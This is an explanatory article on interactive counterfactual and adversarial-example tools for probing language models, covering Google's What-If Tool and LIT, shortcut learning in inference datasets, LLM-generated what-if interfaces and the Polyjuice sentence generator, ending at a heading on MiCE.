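# Interactive What-If Tools and Adversarial Example Generators for Probing Language Models

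## How changing an input tests a language model

A language model is a program that takes text as input and returns more text, a label, or a score. One way to test a model is to change the input, run the model again, and compare the two outputs. The altered input is called a counterfactual because it shows what the model would have done had the original been different. A person can do this by hand for a single sentence. Since about 2018, researchers have also built software for it, including editing interfaces, programs that write altered sentences, and programs that search for inputs the model gets wrong.

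Researchers who study these tools often ask what the tools reveal about the target model (the model being tested) and whether they find failures that fixed benchmarks miss. A fixed benchmark is a set of inputs and scoring rules chosen in advance and used for every model. In interactive probing, a person reads the model's output and uses it to choose the next input.

### Query, edit, rerun, compare

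*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a program that writes counterfactual sentences, starts from the sentence "It is great for kids". Suppose the target model is a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, and it labels this sentence "positive". The tester changes one thing in the sentence, decides what the right label for the new version is, runs the classifier again and compares its output with that label.

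Changing "great" to "not great" makes the right answer negative. If the classifier still returns "positive", its prediction may depend on the word "great" regardless of the negation. Changing "kids" to "adults" should make no difference, because the sentence is praise either way. A switch to "negative" would suggest that the classifier has learned a link between children and good reviews. Changing "kids" to "no one" turns the praise into a complaint without using the word "not". In Wu and colleagues' example, the prediction stays positive after this change, and also after "great" is changed to "scary". They remark that people who write such variants by hand may think of "not great" but overlook "no one".

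A surprising output is a clue, but it can have more than one explanation. The classifier might fail on "no one" because it gives little weight to the end of the sentence, or because "great" outweighs everything else. So the tester tries more inputs, perhaps "No one will find it great" to check the first explanation and "It is fine for no one" to check the second.

The label is the correct answer for an input, whatever the model returns. An edit is label-preserving if it leaves the label unchanged, as "adults" does, and label-flipping if it changes the label, as "not great" and "no one" do. Label-preserving edits can show when a model reacts to something irrelevant, and label-flipping edits can show when it overlooks something relevant. The same edit can be either kind, depending on the task. Replacing "kids" with "adults" preserves the sentiment, but it would flip the label if the task were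 to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### The tasks

Besides sentiment analysis, four other tasks recur in this research.

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The model chooses among three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), "entailment" means that the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "neutral" means that it might be true, and "contradiction" means that it is definitely not true. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

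In duplicate-question detection, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, as a question-and-answer website must do when it merges pages. In toxicity detection, a model decides whether a comment is abusive. People often worry that toxicity classifiers mark harmless comments as toxic because they name a religious or ethnic group. An obvious test is to swap the group's name for another and see whether the score changes.

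When a model writes free text, such as advice or a summary, there is seldom a single right answer, and the same prompt can produce different text each time. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) argue that comparing one output from before an edit with one from after is not enough, since the difference may be chance. Their method replaces a word with a close neighbour and samples many answers to both versions of the prompt. It then measures how similar the original answers are to one another and how similar they are to the answers from the edited prompt. If the two sets of similarities differ by more than chance would explain, the edit had an effect. The comparison uses a numerical representation of meaning, so "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" and "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" count as nearly the same answer.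 In one of their illustrations, a request for legal advice, the output depends on the person's name. The test shows only that the name made a difference, so a person has to judge whether that is a failure.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" reached model testing from two directions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to tell people what would have changed an automated decision about them. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. A counterfactual in this sense is the closest case to the real one that gets a different outcome. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, they search for the altered input $x'$ that solves

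$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises an altered input whose output misses the target, and the second penalises its distance $d$ from the original input. In practice, the search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. The recommended distance adds up the changes in all the features, each measured relative to how much that feature normally varies, which favours altered inputs that change only a few features.

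This procedure does not model how the features affect one another in real life. For example, the applicant's income rises while job, age and address stay the same. Wachter and colleagues accept this because, they argue, accurate causal models are hard to build and people can check or contest a decision without them.

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) centers on causal models and sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what observing one thing tells us about another, written $P(y \mid x)$. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions look back at a particular case, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache, or what Joe, who left college after two years, would have earned if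 he had finished. Pearl writes this as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ are what actually happened. Neither observation nor experiments alone can answer the question about Joe, because nobody can rerun his life. Answering it requires a model of how schooling, salary and other factors affect one another.

A classifier is easier to test than Joe because the tester can run it again. If it always gives the same output for the same input, rerunning it on the edited sentence shows what it would have done with that sentence. The rerun doesn't show what would change in the world outside the model. For example, the lender's model may accept an income of £45,000, but this doesn't show what else would be different about an applicant who earned that much.

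Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, a paper on Google's interface for editing inputs, warn that the two usages of "counterfactual" cause confusion. They follow Wachter and colleagues, except that their tool picks counterfactuals from existing data. The nearest counterfactual to a chosen data point is the most similar one that the model classifies differently. Researchers who work with text often use the word more loosely. For Wu and colleagues, a counterfactual is any fluent variant close to the original, whether or not the output changes. The looser usage suits testing because a model can fail by leaving its output unchanged, as with "great for no one".

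### Black-box access and feature attribution

Editing an input and rerunning the model requires only black-box access, which means the tester can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the numbers inside the model. Outsiders have only this kind of access to many commercial language models. Wexler and colleagues limited their tool to black-box access partly because testers often cannot inspect a model's internals, and partly because a tool that doesn't need them works with almost any model.

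Feature attribution, a related technique, scores each input word by how much it contributed to the output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to compute the score. Occlusion masks or replaces each word in turn and measures how much the output's probability changes. A tester can do this without access to the model's internals if the model reports probabilities. Gradient methods need that access because they estimate the effect of a very small change in a word's internal representation.

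LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is a more elaborate form of deletion. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, records the model's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$, and fits a simple weighted sum $g$ over the words present, $z'$, so as to minimise

$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weights in $g$ are the attribution scores, and a cap on the number of words keeps the result readable.

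Attribution thus condenses many small edits into one score per word. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, groups input edits and attribution together. But a score based on deleting a word may not predict the effect of replacing it. Wu and colleagues give an example from duplicate-question detection. The classifier was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates, and the word "friend" in the second question had a low attribution score. Replacing it with "woman" changed the verdict to non-duplicate. The new verdict is defensible, since the woman may be a stranger, but nobody would have expected it from the score. Replacing "help" with "find" changed the question entirely, yet the classifier still called the pair duplicates.

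### Why a high score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually judge a classifier on a held-out test set, which contains examples with known answers that were kept out of training. A good score shows that the classifier has done more than memorise, but the test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples and share its accidental patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A pattern that predicts the answer within a dataset but has nothing to do with the task is called a shortcut.

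The best-known shortcut in language data links negation to the label "contradiction". For SNLI, a large inference dataset, crowd workers were given an image caption as a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one, and Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicated contradiction. They then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the labels describe how a hypothesis relates to its premise, the classifier got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

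Gururangan and colleagues used those results to divide the test set into easy items, which the premise-blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three strong inference models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Later models have replaced all three, but the pattern remains in the data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a small model that scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always labeled "contradiction".

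Labels were easier to predict from the hypotheses alone when language models wrote them than when people did. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses predicted the correct label 86–96% of the time, compared with 72% on the human-written data.

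A test score barely reflects the problem because the examples that reveal it are rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 examples, of which only 1,521, about 0.7%, are entailments containing a negation word. A model that got every such item wrong would lose less than one percentage point on a test set with the same mix. Editing an input lets a tester check this rare case directly. With the two running dogs as the premise, a tester can change the hypothesis "The dogs are awake" to "The dogs are not asleep". The correct answer is still entailment, but a model that relies on the shortcut will return "contradiction".

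Finding a correlation in the data does not prove that a given model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, two older and fairly small language models, relied on ten suspicious patterns the system had already found in MultiNLI. A language model rewrote examples to remove each pattern while keeping the correct answer, and the system measured how far the target model's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. The test did not show either model relying on one of the strongest correlations, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. In sentiment data, words that correlated with the label were not shortcuts, presumably because sentiment words are what the task is about. In toxicity data, both models relied on all ten patterns found, six of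 which involved the names of demographic groups.

The edits are imperfect evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 of them and found that 94 had kept the correct answer. They also acknowledge that a rewrite cannot keep every other property of a sentence the same.

Evidence on larger models is more limited. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area, but calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because those models' training data could not be confirmed. Its tests did not include reasoning models.

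Once researchers know of a shortcut, they can also test for it with a benchmark of edited inputs. Contrast sets, for example, pair test items with close variants that have a different correct answer. Interactive probing is therefore useful mainly for finding shortcuts that nobody has identified yet.

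## Interfaces for editing inputs and rerunning a model

A tester can edit one sentence and rerun a classifier with a few lines of code. Trying fifty edits, checking whether an odd result recurs in other inputs, or comparing two models takes more code. Wexler and colleagues found that developers typically wrote this code separately for each model. Google has released two free browser-based tools for these tasks. The What-If Tool (2018) suits tables of numbers and categories, such as loan applications, and the Language Interpretability Tool (2020) suits text.

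### The What-If Tool

Wexler and colleagues launched the What-If Tool on 11 September 2018 as part of TensorBoard, a web application that developers use to monitor their models. The user supplies a trained model and a dataset, and the tool draws each record as a dot. The user can sort and colour the dots by any feature or by the model's output, and can click on a dot to change that record's values and rerun the model.

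Wexler and colleagues had hoped that journalists, activists and civil society groups would use the What-If Tool. But a user needs a trained model and a dataset to begin, so the team designed it for people with some experience of machine learning, such as data scientists and computer science students.

Their running example uses US census records and two models, a neural network and a linear classifier, that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They picked a person on whom the two models disagreed. The linear classifier predicted a high income, while the neural network's score for a high income was 0.336, below the 0.5 needed for a positive prediction. When they raised the person's capital gain (profit from selling assets such as shares) from $3,411 to $20,000 and reran the models, the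 network's score rose to 0.991. The linear classifier's prediction stayed positive, so the two models now agreed.

The nearest counterfactual, the most similar person whom the network classified as a high earner, was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of zero. This gave a reason to doubt that the network treats a larger capital gain as a sign of a larger income. Lowering the gain might also raise the score, but the comparison can't establish this because age and hours differ too.

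### Partial dependence plots

To find out, the tester has to change the capital gain and nothing else, and do so for many values. The tool's partial dependence plots automate this. For a record $x$ and a feature $j$, the tool replaces the feature with a series of values $v$, reruns the model each time and plots

$$f(v, x_{-j})$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the other features, which stay as they were. By default it tries ten evenly spaced values between the smallest and the largest in the dataset. For a categorical feature, such as education, it tries the most common categories. A global version averages the results over all $n$ records:

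$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)$$

In the census example, the linear classifier's score rose steadily with capital gain, as it must when the feature has a single positive weight. The neural network's score was high at zero, lower for small gains and high again for large ones. About 90% of the people had a capital gain of zero, and the rest had gains of up to $100,000. Wexler and colleagues conclude from this that the network had learned to largely ignore zeros, while treating a small gain as a sign of a low income. The first edit had therefore shown the effect of one change correctly but was misleading about the general pattern.

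The plots can also mislead. Ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 100,000 are about 11,100 apart, so a dip near 3,411 can fall between two of them unless the user sets a narrower range. The averaged version can hide effects that cancel out. If a feature raises the score for half the records and lowers it equally for the other half, the average is flat even though the model uses the feature for every record. Because the other features stay fixed, some points describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as a teenager with a doctorate.

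### How the tool decides which record is nearest

The search for the nearest counterfactual needs a measure of how different two records are. The tool works out a difference for each feature and then combines them. For a numeric feature, the difference between records $a$ and $b$ is the gap between their values divided by the feature's standard deviation $\sigma_j$, a measure of how widely its values spread:

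$$d_j(a,b) = \frac{|a_j - b_j|}{\sigma_j}$$

For a categorical feature, the difference is 0 if the two values are equal. Otherwise it is the probability that two records picked at random share a value. If $p_v$ is the share of records with value $v$, that probability is

$$d_j(a,b) = \sum_v p_v^2$$

The user can combine the differences with the L1 norm, which adds them up and is the default, or the L2 norm, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

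Suppose two people differ by 6 years of age, by 10 working hours a week and in sex. If the standard deviation is 12 years for age and 10 hours for working time, those differences become 6/12 = 0.5 and 10/10 = 1. If 67% of the records are men and 33% are women, the difference in sex is 0.67² + 0.33², or about 0.56. The total distance is about 2.06 under L1 and the square root of 0.25 + 1 + 0.31, or about 1.25, under L2.

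The choice of norm can change which record is nearest. If one record differs from the selected record by 1 in a single feature and another differs by 0.5 in each of three features, the first is nearer under L1 (1 versus 1.5) and the second is nearer under L2 (about 0.87 versus 1). Wexler and colleagues made L1 the default because non-experts find it more intuitive, and added L2 because early users asked for it.

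The rule for categories has a stranger consequence. The more values a category has, the less a mismatch counts:

| Values in the category | Distance added by a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Two, split 95% and 5% | 0.905 |
| Two, split 67% and 33% | 0.56 |
| Two, equally common | 0.50 |
| Ten, equally common | 0.10 |
| 500, equally common | 0.002 |

This makes some sense, because a difference in a feature is unremarkable if almost any two records differ in it. But if there are 500 equally common employers and age has a standard deviation of 12 years, switching employers would count for as much as being nine days older. A model may well treat the employer as far more important than that.

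Free text is the extreme case because nearly every value is unique. In a dataset of 10,000 different reviews, the probability that two random records share the same text is at most 1 in 10,000, so a difference in text adds almost nothing to the distance. Two reviews that differ by one word are as far apart as two with no words in common. If the text is the only feature, almost every record ties for nearest, so this search can't pick out "It is great for no one" as a close neighbour of "It is great for kids".

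Later versions let users work around the problem. According to TensorBoard's release notes, version 2.1 let users supply their own distance function, such as one that compares sentences by meaning. PAIR, the Google research group behind both tools, later added a search by "attribution distance", which presumably compares each feature's contribution to the outputs instead of the features themselves.

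Even with a good distance function, the tool can only return records that exist in the dataset. This guarantees a realistic example, but in a small dataset the nearest one may be far away, and it may differ in several features. The tester can then copy the differences into the original record one at a time, rerunning the model after each, to see which of them changes the prediction.

### Three case studies

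Wexler and colleagues describe three uses of the tool. In one, a researcher at a large technology company examined a regression model already in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 random test records, edited some by hand, and then looked at the partial dependence plots. The plot for one feature was flat for every record the researcher checked, though they had expected that feature to matter a great deal. The cause was a bug, unnoticed for some time, that kept the feature from reaching the model in production.

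This case is good evidence for editing and rerunning, because the flat plots showed that changing the feature did not change the model's output. The researcher looked at individual records and not only at an average, so effects that cancel out can't explain the result. The plots could not show why the feature had no effect. A feature that was not useful in training might also have no effect, so the researcher had to read the code to find the bug.

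In another case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a later value of a patient's health measure from an earlier one. The older version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted the training data and found that the later measurement was almost always higher than the earlier one in the older version's data, but not in the newer version's. The code that prepared the older data had swapped the first and last measurements. Error rates had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the training, validation and test data, so the model was "just solving a different problem," as the engineer put it. The engineer found the bug without editing any inputs.

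In the third case, MIT students studied stops by the Boston police, using a public dataset of more than 150,000 encounters between 2011 and 2015. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether the police would search or frisk the person, given the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and place, and the officer's identity. They hadn't planned to look closely at the officers. But when they asked for nearest counterfactuals, they found that, apart from date and time, many of the closest records differed from the original only in the officer's ID. They concluded that age, gender and race mattered, as they had expected, but that the officer was the most important input.

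The distance rule made that pattern much easier to find. If the data included 500 officers with equal numbers of stops, a different officer would add 0.002 to the distance, while a different gender would add at least 0.5, the minimum for any two-valued feature. If one record with the opposite prediction differed only in officer and another only in gender, the tool would always show the one with the different officer. The students would therefore have seen officers come up repeatedly even if gender had affected the predictions just as much.

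However, the classifier gave different predictions for the two records in each pair, so the rule can't cause a flip. The date and time could still explain one, because the students ignored them when comparing records but the classifier used them. For any given pair, changing only the officer's ID and rerunning the classifier would show whether the ID alone flips the prediction. The students did edit records by hand, but Wexler and colleagues don't say how many of these pairs the students checked. The students also concentrated on records with scores close to 0.5, where a small change is enough to flip the prediction.

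The classifier's predictions therefore depended on the officer, which a tester who looked only at race and gender would have missed. But the officer may not have mattered most. To compare features more fairly, a tester could change each one in turn and measure the average change in the score. Counting how often some value flips the prediction would favor features with many values, since a feature with hundreds of values has hundreds of chances to flip it. The result also doesn't establish that individual officers behaved differently, because an officer's ID may stand in for something missing from the data, such as the officer's unit or the kind of call they usually answer.

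Wexler and colleagues report these cases without a control group of similar developers who had the same models, the same amount of time and their usual tools, so the cases can't show how many of these problems people would have found anyway. They also don't show how often users searched and found nothing, or came away with a wrong idea about their model. Before release, four teams and eight individuals at Google tried the tool on their own models, and five novices and more than 70 members of the public later attended workshops. The designers used those sessions to improve the tool. For example, users found it confusing when dots rearranged themselves each time they moved a threshold, so the designers replaced the dots in that view with simpler charts.

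### The Language Interpretability Tool

The What-If Tool can display text, but it treats a whole sentence as a single value. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar program for language models, usually called LIT. The user can type a sentence, press a button and see the model's prediction, or load a whole dataset and examine it through panels called modules.

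One module lists the data in a searchable table, another lets the user edit a chosen sentence, and a third shows accuracy and similar measures. Salience maps colour each word by its feature attribution score, and a plot places sentences near each other if the model represents them similarly. The modules are linked, so when the user selects a cluster of sentences in the plot, the accuracy figures cover only that cluster. The user can save any selection as a slice to return to later, and can view two models on the same sentence, or one model on two sentences, side by side.

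LIT can also generate new inputs, whereas the What-If Tool's counterfactual search only finds existing ones. LIT's built-in generators include word substitution, such as "great" to "terrible"; back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back; and HotFlip, which searches for adversarial examples. LIT records which original each new sentence came from, so the user can compare the two. The user still has to decide whether each edit changes the label.

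Tenney and colleagues demonstrate LIT with three examples. In the first, they tested whether a sentiment classifier, a version of BERT, could handle negation in sentences from film reviews. A search for "not" found 56 sentences, and the classifier got all of them right. One was "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience map suggested that "not" and "ultimate" had the most influence on the negative prediction. As a reader would expect, the prediction became strongly positive when they removed "not", and mildly positive when they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst".

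The slice covers many sentences, but only ones in the dataset. If the 56 were a random sample of sentences containing "not", a perfect score would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Searching for "not" also misses other negations, such as "no one" or "hardly". The edits show that the classifier responded to "not" in a particular sentence and didn't simply treat the word as a sign of a bad review. But two edits to one sentence are too few to estimate how often it fails.

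The next example concerned gender bias in a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence in the test dataset, Winogender, mentions a person by occupation, such as a technician, and another participant, such as a customer. In a sentence like "The technician told the customer that she had finished the repair", "she" refers to the technician, and changing "she" to "he" should not change the answer. Tenney and colleagues selected sentences where the pronoun referred to the worker and women made up less than 25% of the occupation's US workforce. The model was right 83% of the time when the pronoun was male and 37.5% when it was female.

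This is a large difference, and an overall accuracy score would not have shown it. The sentences came from a fixed benchmark that other researchers had designed to test for this bias. LIT added a quick way to move between a pair of sentences that differ in one pronoun and the accuracy for a whole slice, so the user could follow up a suspicion about one sentence by measuring the difference across many.

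In the last example, Tenney and colleagues looked for the source of an error in a summary of a news article. The model, T5, had written that the cricketer "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain", followed by a name. LIT showed that the model had given the word "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point. They then used LIT to retrieve the 25 training examples that the model represented most similarly. In these examples, "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. The researchers suggest that the examples gave the model a strong tendency to produce the mistaken phrase.

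That explanation is plausible but untested. A search for examples similar to an article about a cricket captain will return articles about captains, whether or not they caused the error. A stronger test would be to remove those examples, retrain the model and see whether the error goes away. Editing the article requires no retraining, but it would show how the model responds to a different input, not where it learned that response.

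### Size limits

Both tools have to respond quickly to each click, which limits how much data they can handle. The What-If Tool keeps everything in the memory of the user's computer, which also lets people work with sensitive records they aren't allowed to send to a server. Wexler and colleagues estimated that an ordinary laptop could handle about 100,000 records with 10 to 100 features each, or about 2,000 images of 78 by 64 pixels.

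In 2020, Tenney and colleagues put LIT's limit at about 10,000 examples. According to PAIR's *Releases*, version 0.5 (2022) performed better on datasets of up to 100,000. These limits matter most when looking for rare failures. If one input in 10,000 triggers a failure, a dataset of 10,000 will contain one such input on average, and about 37% of datasets that size will contain none.

### Later versions and support for generative models

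The What-If Tool is still available, but Google no longer supports it within TensorBoard. By version 2.13, TensorBoard's developers had redirected "the unsupported What-If Tool plugin" to LIT because it was causing software conflicts. TensorFlow's official guide, *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard*, still has instructions for opening the tool from TensorBoard's menu, which can confuse new users. A separate version runs in notebooks, which combine code with its results. In November 2026, its download page, PAIR's *What-If Tool notebook widget*, still offered version 1.8.1. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, as of May 2025 the tool's code had last changed in September 2024 and 91 issues were open.

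LIT now does much of what the What-If Tool does. According to the notes in PAIR's collection, version 0.4 added partial dependence plots, early support for tables and images, and generators that look for a minimal change that flips a prediction. These generators work on both text and tables, so users no longer have to rely on finding a suitable record in the data. The developers renamed the program the Learning Interpretability Tool in version 0.5, keeping the abbreviation.

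Version 1.1 added support for generative models, which write text instead of choosing a label. Users of these models often want to know which part of a long prompt led to a particular part of the answer.

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) describes this feature. The user selects part of the output, and LIT highlights the words, sentences or paragraphs of the prompt that most influenced it. The user then edits the prompt and runs the model again. The paper's case studies include prompts with worked examples and prompts with written principles for the model to follow. If a wrong answer depends heavily on one of the worked examples, for instance, the user can rewrite that example and see whether the answer improves.

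The user can choose which words to edit from the highlighting, then rerun the model to check whether those words affect the output. Replacing a low-scoring word can still change the output, as with "friend" in the duplicate-question example. A generative model's answers also vary by chance, so the user should run the original and edited inputs several times each.

According to PAIR's release notes, version 1.1.1 extended this feature to more models, including Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. Version 1.3 changed how users can run LIT on Google Cloud, and its notes also list Gemini among the models users can examine. SourceForge (2024), a software download site, dates that version to October 2024. In November 2026, the current release on the download page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, was version 1.3.1, and the developers described LIT there as a research project under active development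 by a small team. LIT is therefore the better maintained of the two tools, but version 1.3 predates the language models now in wide use. Newer tools for comparing prompts offer some of the same functions.

### Interfaces that a language model builds

With either tool, the user has to learn which panel to use for which question. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested having a language model build an interface from a plain-English question about business data. They wrote or generated 405 questions about five datasets, such as what would happen to the number of customers leaving a bank if complaints fell by half. Some questions were about the nearest counterfactual to a customer who the model predicts will leave.

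Three language models, all since replaced by newer ones, were each given 150 of the questions and had to write a complete program with a predictive model, sliders and a chart. The program failed to produce a working interface in 20.7% of cases for GPT-5, 44.7% for GPT-4o and 17.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the working interfaces, between 35.5% and 81.9%, depending on the model, got at least one part of the question wrong. Many had the wrong objective, such as optimising total spending when the question was about the likelihood of a response. Others left out a constraint.

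These mistakes are hard to notice because the sliders move and the numbers change as expected. One question asked how much two kinds of advertising would have to increase for sales to pass $950,000, considering only weeks with fewer than 15,000 views of a certain kind. GPT-5's interface wrongly reported that sales would peak at $933,027. Its program had trained the predictive model on all the weeks. It had also searched a fixed grid of increases that was too coarse for the data, so predicted sales barely changed across the grid. An interface that handled the question correctly found a solution with predicted sales of $1,253,612.

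Gathani and colleagues propose that the language model first fill in a short specification with named fields, including which records to use, what to change, what to predict and which limits to respect. A conventional program then turns the specification into an interface, always in the same way. A person can check the fields against the question without reading code. For example, one question was which variables best predicted an outcome, and the language model set the number of variables to −5 instead of 5. The resulting interface listed the least useful variables and looked normal, but the minus sign was easy to see in the specification.

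The extra step didn't make the language models reliable. Of 1,215 specifications from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 52.42% were initially correct. After people identified the type of error in each faulty specification and the language model tried to fix it, 80.42% were correct, though some repairs introduced new errors. The researchers had also corrected mistakes about the type of question before the specifications were written, so a fully automatic system would probably do worse. They caution against comparing these figures with those for the directly written interfaces, because the two experiments measured different things.

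Language models correctly judged whether a specification contained an error only about 64% of the time, and they were poor at identifying the type of error. Running the program doesn't reveal every error either, since a program with a missing constraint runs without an error message. The method therefore depends on a person who can read the specification and spot the mistake. Gathani and colleagues have not yet tested whether ordinary users can do this.

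## Programs that write counterfactual sentences

LIT's generators make a few fixed kinds of edit, and the tester has to think of any others. In 2021, Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice to vary almost any sentence in many ways.

The design of Polyjuice had four aims. A variant should be close to the original, so that a tester can trace a change in the output to a small change in the input. It should be fluent, because a model may react oddly to garbled text for reasons that don't matter in practice. The user should be able to control the kind of change. The variants should also be diverse enough to include edits that the user would not have thought of. Polyjuice doesn't use the target model or try to produce a particular label, so a person or another program has to pick out the useful variants.

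### How Polyjuice writes a variant

Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. To get a negated version of "It is great for kids", the user gives it a prompt with three parts:

1. the original sentence, "It is great for kids"
2. a control code that names the kind of change, here "negation"
3. a copy of the sentence with blanks where new text can go, "It is ___ great for ___"

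Polyjuice fills the first blank with "not" and the second with "children", giving "It is not great for children". A blank can take several words, so the user could also put a single blank after "It is". If the user leaves out the code or the blanks, Polyjuice chooses them.

The blanks help because GPT-2 can only use text that comes earlier. If it rewrote the sentence from left to right, it would generate each new word without access to the words that had to follow. With the third part in the prompt, it has the words on both sides of each blank.

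There are eight control codes:

| Code | What changes | "A dog is embraced by the woman" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A negation appears or disappears | A dog is not embraced by the woman |
| Quantifier | A number or quantity | Three dogs are embraced by the woman |
| Lexical | One word, with the grammar kept | A dog is attacked by the woman |
| Resemantic | A short phrase | A dog is wrapped in a blanket |
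| Insert | A phrase is new | A dog is embraced by the little woman |
| Delete | A phrase is gone | A dog is embraced |
| Restructure | The grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman |
| Shuffle | Words or phrases trade places | A woman is embraced by the dog |

Wu and colleagues trained Polyjuice on existing collections of paired sentences, including test items that researchers had edited by hand, film reviews that crowd workers had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, and paraphrases. A program compared the two sentences in each pair to work out which code described the change, which gave 186,451 labelled pairs. The same change can fit blanks of different sizes, so the researchers turned the pairs into 657,144 training prompts, about 3.5 per pair. Some codes had far more examples than others, with 44,750 pairs for lexical changes and only 3,462 for changes of quantifier.

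Some combinations of code and blanks still produce nonsense. To filter it out, Polyjuice scores the original and the variant with GPT-2 and discards the variant if its log-probability is more than 10 points lower. A stricter limit would remove more nonsense, along with some sentences that are fluent but surprising.

### How well it works, and what it saves

Wu and colleagues compared Polyjuice with ordinary GPT-2 and with T5 and RoBERTa, two models that can fill in hidden words, on 300 sentences. They measured the variants' closeness to the original sentence by counting changed words and comparing grammatical structure, and their diversity by how little the variants of a sentence overlapped. Polyjuice best balanced closeness and diversity. GPT-2 was at a disadvantage on closeness because it saw only the first two words of each sentence and had to make up the rest.

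The test of Polyjuice's control codes used 300 prompts per code and counted a success if at least one of the top three outputs made the requested kind of change. The baseline was how often the same change appeared in the outputs of a version trained without codes. The codes raised the success rate by 26 percentage points on average. Quantifiers gained the least, 6 points (from 50% to 56%). Negation gained the most, 42 points from a baseline of 5%, but more than half of the prompts with the negation code still produced no negation in the top three outputs. In some prompts, such as "a dog is embraced by a ___", nothing that fits the blank is likely to negate the sentence.

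Crowd workers rated between 76% and 86% of the variants as fluent, depending on the task. Two workers also chose the correct label for each variant, which took a median of 10 seconds. The researchers kept a variant only if both workers chose the same label and at least one found it valid. After the researchers also removed careless workers, each usable inference example took about 36 seconds. In an earlier project, crowd workers took about two minutes to write one by hand, before any quality checks.

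That is a saving of about 70%, but workers in the earlier project wrote edits that changed the label, whereas a Polyjuice variant may or may not change it. A tester who needs label-changing edits may have to label several variants to get one.

The generated counterfactuals worked well as training data. An inference model trained with 1,574 of them scored 57.7% on one set of difficult items, compared with 55.8% for a model trained with hand-written counterfactuals and 54.5% for one trained only on ordinary examples. On most other test sets, the three models scored within about a point of one another.

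Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of codes is not exhaustive and that the training pairs make some changes more likely than others. For example, Polyjuice slightly favours negative words over positive ones in some contexts. It can also miss changes that depend on context or knowledge of the subject. They worry, too, that users will accept its suggestions too quickly and become less inventive. If so, a tester could collect many variants that all miss the same kind of failure.

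### MiCE: searching for an edit that flips the prediction

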